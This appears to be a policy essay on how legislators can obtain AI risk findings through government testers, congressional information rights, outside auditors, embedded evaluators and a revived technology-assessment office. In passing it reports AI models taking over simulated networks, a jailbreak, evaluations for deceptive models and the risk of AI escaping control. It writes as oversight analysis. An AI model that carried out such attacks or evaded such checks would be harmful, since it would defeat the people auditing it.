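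The other test used AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones". Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the step counts are more informative than the takeover.

The testers ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled, which an outsider with an ordinary account could not have done. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

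The institutes also told readers what weakened their results. They could run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders. A committee aide could read the document in ten minutes and know who had run the model, how often, and under what conditions. Three weeks later Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, quoted the finding about safeguards in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

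### CAISI in 2026

Khanna was writing to complain that CAISI had stopped publishing other findings. By then its troubles had lasted four months.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. Chris Fall replaced him. In May, soon after CAISI signed the new testing agreements, the department deleted their description from its website without explanation.

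On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing. It does not name CAISI, but it gives CAISI's parent institute an advisory role.

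The order tells officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". It makes no provision for telling Congress.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the report. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, was among those who gave the instruction. Officials were worried at the time that criminals or hostile states would misuse models such as Mythos. The Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

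On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, it shut both models down worldwide. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, but Transformer found that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. The department partly restored access on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

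That same day Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". In his letter, reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), he supported the NSA's new role but argued that published findings help researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Some work continued during the pause. CAISI (2026) finished and published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 8 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3, also Chinese, followed. Fall resigned in July after three months in the job (Stanciuc, 2026), and the head of the parent institute became acting director.

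In a letter dated 13 August, Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify the changes of leadership, the deleted web page and the blocked reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also noted that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had directed it to do that research.

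The White House took closer control in the autumn. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI, and a voluntary accord with the industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Within days it also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

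On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the White House had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. CAISSI still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

### What the executive can keep to itself

These events support the main objection to government testers, which is that an executive can withhold findings just as a company can. It can leave out a subject, as CAISI reportedly did with Chinese propaganda, or delay publication, as it did in June. It can also be vague, as when the Commerce Department justified the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by citing a security concern without disclosing what it was. The concern later turned out to be a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

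An executive also has its own reasons to keep quiet or exaggerate. The American government buys AI models, uses them for spying and defence, promotes their developers abroad and, in 2026, was in open dispute with one of those developers. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, because a department meant to promote economic growth may not welcome findings that slow an industry down. Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. The British government has partnership agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and AISI belongs to a government department, so ministers could order it to keep quiet too.

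Officials have good reasons for some secrecy, and Budd accepted that CAISI could not publish everything. Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president might bring CAISI more influence and money. But neither point is a reason to withhold the findings from a committee that can keep them secret.

Legislators complained about this kind of exclusion. In the spring, 32 House members of both parties asked Cairncross for a staff briefing within 30 days on the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos, according to Axios' *Scoop: Lawmakers press White House to act on AI cyber threats*. On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about the Anthropic shutdown, complaining that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had spent 18 days negotiating "outside of public view" (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). The senators added that the executive must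 keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers Congress has delegated to it.

The five senators' questions suggest that they knew little about the talks, though they did not say outright that no legislator had known. They asked which agencies evaluate a model's risks, by what standards, and whether independent experts take part. One of the five, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, 2026). If anyone in Congress outside the president's party should have had a private briefing, he should have.

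The companies learned only slightly more than the senators. At a meeting in early August, the White House showed them the final version of its voluntary testing framework but did not let them scan or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were working largely from memory. One source described the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean".

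One answer is to give the testers a firmer basis in law. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Obernolte that would do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise CAISI's authorised budget to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Putting the agency in law would make it harder to abolish, but its director would still work for the Commerce Secretary, who works for the president. A secretary who can tell an agency operating under an executive order to stop publishing can probably tell an agency established by statute to do the same, unless the statute forbids it.

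ARI's plan would make more information public. The government would publish every developer's safety framework and a yearly report that combined the developers' confidential filings. Each part of the system would expire after nine years, and the Government Accountability Office would review it beforehand. But the plan does not require anyone to brief a committee on a particular finding. If government testers watched a model take over a replica bank network, legislators might see the result only years later, combined with others.

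### Laws that give legislators secret information

Supporters of government testing can reply that a legislature need not rely on the executive's goodwill, because it can pass a law entitling it to the findings. Congress has done this for secret and highly technical subjects, first nuclear weapons and later intelligence.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress and required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed" of the commission's activities. The commission built the country's nuclear weapons and later promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required other agencies to supply any nuclear information the committee requested.

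This worked better than most such arrangements. The committee had its own staff with security clearances and, unlike most joint committees, could write legislation. The commission needed its support for new projects, so officials had a reason to keep it informed. Its members knew enough to press for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, while the president's advisers were still arguing about it in secret.

The failures of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy came mostly from how it used its rights to information. In the late 1940s it went without knowing how many atomic bombs the United States had, partly because its members feared a leak. The fear was reasonable. In January 1953, while on a train, the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret extract from a history of the hydrogen bomb written by the committee's staff.

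The committee also became an advocate for the industry it oversaw. In 1965 the commission had a draft study of the worst accident that a large reactor could have. The commission's chairman told the committee that the damage could be substantially greater than an earlier study had estimated. The commission did not release the draft until 1973, and the committee did not force it to do so sooner. Other members of Congress had no comparable source of information. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

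Congress reused the phrase for the spy agencies. After investigations in the mid-1970s uncovered assassination plots and spying on Americans, the Senate and the House each set up an intelligence committee. A 1980 law requires agency heads to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The committees hold closed hearings, employ cleared staff and write a yearly bill that authorises the agencies' spending.

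The duty to inform the committees has exceptions, and there is no penalty for breaching it. Agencies must inform the committees only as far as is consistent with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, and the president may limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight leaders of Congress. In January 1986 President Reagan approved secret arms sales to Iran and directed the CIA not to tell Congress. The committees found out in November, after a Lebanese magazine published the story.

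The CIA's interrogation programme is a closer parallel to the problem with AI testing, because the Senate Intelligence Committee was briefed and the briefings were wrong. When the CIA began using its harshest methods in 2002, it told only the leaders of the House and Senate intelligence committees. The full Senate committee first heard about the methods in September 2006, hours before President Bush announced the programme to the public. Its staff later went through more than six million pages of CIA records and concluded, in a summary the committee published in 2014, that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information about how well the methods worked. Although the committee had a right to be informed, it did not get accurate information until its own staff could read the underlying records.

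A briefing without staff can be nearly useless on a technical subject. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, then the committee's senior Democrat, was briefed on a secret NSA surveillance programme and was not allowed to discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate what he had heard. A senator would be in much the same position if the NSA described a model's performance on a classified benchmark and no aide who knew what elicitation was could attend.

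It is also unclear how far the 1980 duty covers AI testing. The NSA is an intelligence agency, and Warner's remark in June about Mythos and classified systems suggests that some information is reaching the committees. But the NSA could argue that measuring a commercial product is not an intelligence activity. CAISI, the Treasury and the Commerce Department are not intelligence agencies. Clayton's appointment to lead the Super Intelligence Force may bring more of this work within the duty, but it could equally put the work behind the secrecy rules that constrained Rockefeller.

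Britain gives its legislators weaker rights. Under a 2013 law, ministers can withhold sensitive information from Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, and the prime minister can cut material from its reports if publishing it would harm the agencies' work. The committee sent Boris Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019. He cleared it only after the December general election, and it came out in July 2020.

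### Freedom of information and the letters of 2026

A third right is already law and covers every federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, with exemptions for matters such as trade secrets and classified documents, but it also provides that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". An agency that uses the trade secrets exemption to refuse a newspaper a developer's confidential filing cannot use it to refuse a committee. This matters for the reporting plans now under discussion because ARI would use those exemptions to keep developers' filings confidential.

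However, the provision only removes an excuse for refusing and does not require an agency to hand anything over. Officials can still rely on executive privilege, secrecy rules or another statute. If they refuse, a committee has to issue a subpoena, hold up a nomination or cut a budget.

Most legislators may not benefit from the Freedom of Information Act's provision that its exemptions give agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department reads "Congress" to mean the two chambers and their committees, normally acting through a chair, and treats a legislator who requests records alone like any member of the public. In 1971 Representative Patsy Mink and 32 colleagues sued for documents about an underground nuclear test in Alaska. The Supreme Court applied the ordinary exemptions and ruled in 1973 that judges could not inspect the classified papers. Congress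 changed the law the next year to let judges inspect them.

On the Justice Department's reading, the 2026 letters had no special force. Budd wrote as a single senator, and Khanna as a committee's senior Democrat, not its chair. The five senators were all in the minority. Every committee chair belonged to the president's party and so had the least reason to embarrass the administration. The members most eager for CAISI's findings could not compel anyone to produce them. The atomic and intelligence laws avoid this problem because the duty they impose is owed to a whole committee, including its minority members. New York's RAISE Act does something similar on a smaller scale by sending the state's yearly report to minority leaders as well.

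## The case for outside auditors

Companies and governments can both withhold findings from legislators by citing the need for secrecy. Supporters of outside audits accept that much of this secrecy is justified. They want independent specialists to read the confidential material and publish conclusions that legislators can rely on, much as accountants check a company's books without publishing them.

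Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for outside auditors in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that publishing more would not be enough, because many of the relevant details are "legitimately confidential" and need an expert to interpret. One example is the model that took over a replica of a bank's network in three of ten attempts. Its developer could not publish the transcripts without teaching criminals the attack, and few committee aides could tell from them whether the replica resembled a real bank. An auditor could read the transcripts, question the engineers and tell the public whether the developer had described the test fairly. Public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

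Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its use of unreleased models and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and see how the company allocates its computing power. The allocation records could help expose tests that the company abandoned, because every test uses computing power even if nobody writes up the result.

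Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to start testing models earlier. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the company points out that the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

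Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that rank audits by how much they can establish. At level 1, which they equate with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at the company as a whole. They could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

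Findings also go out of date, as AISI's did when a later version of Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower exercise. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically once the conditions no longer hold.

Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would gain work if a law required audits. These staff also know better than most people what developers will and won't show outside assessors.

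### The FRONTIER Act's two kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require different audits of developers of different sizes.

The bill would also require "large" developers, the ones that must publish a safety framework, to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would decide whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls.

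This auditor would check whether the company followed its framework, not whether the framework was good. A company that never tested its model against a bank's network would pass if the framework didn't call for that test. But if the framework did call for it, and managers ignored the three takeovers when they decided to release the model, the auditor should find that departure in the company's records.

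A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and practices were adequate. The bill's standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the assessment would cover internal use as well as released models. The process would run as follows:

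1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes the licensing rules. Applicants submit their proposed tests and methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry.
2. After the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room to take on a client, very large developers have a year to hire one.
3. The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the government doesn't have to wait for the company to pass on an edited version.
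4. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will act on any recommendations, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of that response.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its own account, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

An IVO would have seven days to report a finding that an earlier favourable judgement no longer held. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

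Both kinds of auditor would have a right to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed. In the yearly audit, however, the developer could forbid note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The developer could impose only "narrowly tailored" restrictions on an IVO, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

Developers could redact the published versions on much the same grounds as their own reports, so a developer could plausibly remove the bank test to protect its cybersecurity. An attorney general who thought a redaction in an IVO's report was excessive could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could also read the full report on request. The bill is inconsistent about the yearly audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary access only to the redacted report,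 while another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the full version.

Congress would receive none of these reports directly. Members could read the public, redacted copies online, and a committee could ask the Under Secretary for more. The bill exempts the IVOs' reports from Freedom of Information Act requests, but that should not stop a committee from obtaining them. Brundage and colleagues also do not include legislators among the recipients of unredacted audits, which would go to company boards and executives and, "in some cases", to regulators.

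The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year to one committee in each chamber of Congress on the market for IVOs. Each report would cover how many IVOs held licences, whether they could meet demand, how independent they were of the AI industry and what might make them more independent. The first would be due a year after the bill became law, when the licensing rules might be only six months old and no developer would yet have had to hire an IVO.

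### Conflicts of interest and lawsuits

In the yearly audit, the auditor and the audited party could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. IVOs would have to disclose where their money came from. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence, or if it verified a model whose safeguards proved inadequate and had not both warned of the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy.

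The bill would also shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by an IVO's wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A bank that lost $1 billion to an AI hacker could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had been careless.

The sponsors presumably fear that no organisation would become an IVO if one disaster could bankrupt it. But investors can sometimes sue an accountant over a negligent audit, which gives accountants a reason to be careful that IVOs would lack. The bill sets fines for developers that break the assessment rules but none for IVOs. The main sanction for an IVO would be losing its licence, and an Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one if there were only two or three IVOs.

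Illinois will require a simpler audit from 2028. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These audits are closest to the FRONTIER Act's yearly check. The federal bill would override state rules on audits, so Illinois could lose its requirement before the first audit takes place.

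### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies have voluntarily let outside evaluators in. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared such a team to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic began doing this with METR the next month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives much the same reason as Brundage and colleagues: the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish information that would help criminals or competitors.

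Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on equipment the company supplies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended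 on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Even so, METR caught something that no one without its access could have. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR had read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was probably true, but a legislator who read it could easily have imagined a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

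OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Transluce, one of the four, is a nonprofit that will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour, on terms set out in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI supplies the computing power and equipment. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI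 uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo's team of six will work for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

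These terms matter most for the models outsiders know least about. If the model in the bank test were used only inside OpenAI, Transluce could tell the board's committee about the three takeovers but not the public. An Apollo evaluator who heard about them from an engineer would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof before publishing, and a legislator would learn at most that some information was missing.

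Goodfire has a different role. According to Mowshowitz, its work resembles a contractor's and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He thinks all four are good choices and welcomes the pilot, but argues that it falls well short of what Altman pledged.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. METR later criticised Anthropic's "factor of 2", so the ties have not silenced it, but the criticism was mild and METR needed Anthropic's goodwill to keep working there.

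### The Gujarat experiment

In all these arrangements the developer chooses who examines it. The FRONTIER Act would ban fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still replace an IVO whose reports it disliked.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan measured how much an auditor's independence matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

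With the regulator's help, the economists ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories. They left 240 under the old system and randomly selected 233 for a new one, which changed several things together:

- The economists assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent technicians re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

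Technicians also took their own measurements at factories under the old system to check the ordinary reports. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in their smoke. The technicians found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit. This held when the economists compared the same auditing firms under both systems, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest firms. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of the typical spread between factories (0.21 standard deviations). The worst polluters made the largest cuts.

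The incentive to please a client plausibly carries over to AI auditing. Even a nonprofit that refuses payment may feel it, since an evaluator that needs access to a company's secrets can't do its work if the company withdraws that access. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

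Re-checking an AI test would be harder than putting a second probe in the same chimney, because a second tester may use different elicitation and honestly get a different answer. Results also vary by chance, even under identical conditions. If a model's true success rate against the bank network is 30%, ten new attempts would produce three takeovers on average, but there is about a 30% chance of getting one or fewer, or five or more. A useful re-check would need the same version of the model, the same software and token budget, and many more attempts.

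Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that no comparable limit exists for the danger that AI systems escape human control, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra therefore thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards. This objection is stronger against an IVO's judgement that risks are acceptable than against a yearly check on whether a company followed its own rules. It also applies less to hacking, where testers can at least count takeovers.

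Another difference is that AI has only a handful of developers and few competent evaluators. Random assignment can break up cosy relationships among hundreds of factories and many auditing firms, but in AI it would soon pair the same developers and evaluators again. The experiment also cannot show how much each change contributed, so a legislature that copied only one of them should not expect an 80% improvement.

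The FRONTIER Act includes a partial version of the re-checks. The Under Secretary could order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings but would not have to, and the bill does not require that a different IVO do them.

### A clearinghouse for audits

Garcia and Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) comes closer to the Gujarat design. It proposes that the federal government create a clearinghouse to accredit auditors, collect fees from participating companies and assign auditors to audits. Developers would no longer choose their auditors, so an auditor who reported the bank takeovers would have less reason to fear losing the next contract.

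Brundage and colleagues propose a looser form of supervision, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, to inspect and discipline accounting firms. Listed companies still choose and pay their own accountants, so this model would keep the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat.

A company that expected bad results would have the most reason not to opt in to the clearinghouse's fees, unless the law made participation compulsory or valuable. A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh warn that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so they propose leaving the audits to private firms under government supervision. But officials who controlled the assignments could send a lenient auditor to a favoured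 company and a harsh one to a company in dispute with the White House, as Anthropic was in 2026. Choosing the auditor by public lottery, as the economists' random assignment in effect did, would make this harder.

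## The case for a legislature's own technical staff

Company engineers, government testers and auditors all answer to someone other than the legislature. Supporters of in-house expertise want legislators to hire scientists and engineers who work only for them. Congress did so from the 1970s to 1995 through its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

OTA grew out of a complaint much like today's. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett objected that committees too often took expert advice on a proposed programme from the scientists who had conceived it and would spend the money. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes this speech and several like it. The experts Bartlett distrusted worked on federal programmes, but the people who know most about AI models work for private companies, which greatly affects what a revived OTA could achieve.

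### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972 to provide early notice of the good and bad effects of new technologies. A committee chair could request a study, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's governing board could also start one, as could its director after consulting the board. Other members had no right to request a study. Even so, OTA received many more requests than it could handle, according to Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*.

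The Technology Assessment Board set policy for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and appointed its director for up to six years. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director, who could not vote. The chair alternated between the Senate and the House. An advisory council, made up of ten outside experts and the heads of two other congressional agencies, reviewed OTA's work when the board asked.

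For each study, OTA's staff assembled outside advisers, reviewers and people with a stake in the subject, and hired contractors for much of the research. A full assessment took 18 months on average and could run to hundreds of pages. It set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any of them. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has explained that many members of Congress do not want to be told what to do and would rather have a trustworthy account of their choices.

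Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $2 million in its first year and $21.3 million in 1995. It capped the permanent staff at 143 for most of OTA's last decade, though contractors brought the total to about 200. In 1995 Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, told colleagues that 58% of its staff had doctorates, compared with 4% at Congress's auditing agency. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) reprints his remarks.

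OTA produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents. Members of Congress who want to revive it say that one study of the Social Security Administration's computers saved more than $350 million, and that others led Congress to abolish the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, saving tens of billions (Duffany, 2025, *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*). The second claim probably gives OTA too much credit, since falling oil prices had also weakened the case for synthetic fuel.

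### A study of missile defence

OTA's work on missile defence shows how a requested study could lead to a political fight. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The next year OTA published a sceptical background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of revealing sensitive information. Heritage also noted that experts from the SDI programme and from Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, but Heritage described the analysts as unsympathetic to missile defence.

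In late 1985 Congress passed a spending law that required its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study whether the proposed missile shield could work and survive an attack. In accompanying instructions, Congress also told OTA to examine the software. OTA delivered a classified report in 1987 and, after negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could include, published an unclassified version in 1988. OTA judged that there was a significant chance the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a war, partly because nobody could test the software under realistic conditions.

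Opponents of SDI now had an authoritative study to cite. Congress kept giving the programme less money than Reagan requested, though members had other reasons, including the budget deficit. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on SDI "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House, credited OTA with seeing that the technology would not work as claimed and saying so.

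OTA could do this work because the government held most of the facts. The 1972 act required federal agencies to give OTA the information it asked for.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won the House in 1994 for the first time in 40 years, on a platform that promised to cut committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman argue that the new Speaker, Newt Gingrich, wanted to abolish a congressional agency to give his party the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was an easy target because it used less than 1% of the legislative branch's budget and mainly served committees, which were facing cuts of their own. A Heritage Foundation witness told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but recommended abolishing it.

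Robert Walker, a former Republican chair of the House Science Committee, said that OTA's reports often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders replied that its staff also testified, briefed members and wrote shorter papers. Slowness would be a bigger problem with AI. Models went from failing all of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises in early 2025 to passing most of them a year later. An 18-month OTA study started in April 2025 would not have been published until October 2026.

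Representative Ron Packard, a California Republican who managed the spending bill, praised OTA's staff but said other agencies did the same work. He named the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers members' questions. Senator Daniel Inouye, a Hawaii Democrat, replied that GAO was made up of auditors and accountants, not scientists, and that the other agencies were likely to face cuts too. An attempt to move OTA's work into CRS nearly succeeded, according to Graves and Schuman, but the Librarian of Congress, who oversees CRS, opposed it.

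The most serious complaint was bias. The journalist Donald Lambro wrote in 1980 that OTA's studies concentrated on the interests of Senator Ted Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and always agreed with his views. In 1984 Heritage found OTA's quality controls as careful as those of similar agencies, but still thought Congress should investigate its balance. Peha considers such suspicion unsurprising, because one party had dominated Congress throughout OTA's existence. Grassley, a Republican who had served on the board since 1987, defended OTA as "one of the few truly neutral sources of information". Most Republicans remained unconvinced, even though the board was divided equally between the parties.

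Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the 1972 act. OTA still exists in law, with no board, director or money.

### What Congress has now

GAO took over much of the work. In 2019 it formed a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer. GAO told Duffany in September 2025 that it had published close to 40 technology assessments since 2019. It also writes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said the agency could now meet "almost any" congressional need in science and technology. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace OTA.

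The team is also exposed to disputes about the rest of GAO. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's budget while GAO was investigating whether the White House had illegally withheld money that Congress had approved. The committee's Republican chair, Tom Cole, said the cut would curtail GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Gene Dodaro, then head of GAO, warned that he would have to end technical assistance to committees and reduce investment in science and technology. Congress did not enact the cut, but Cole's criticism resembled the charge that had contributed to OTA's closure.

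CRS mostly summarises existing research, often at short notice. This suits a member who has a hearing in three days and wants to know what a token budget is. But fewer people are available to use the answer, because committees employed 38% fewer staff in 2015 than in 1981.

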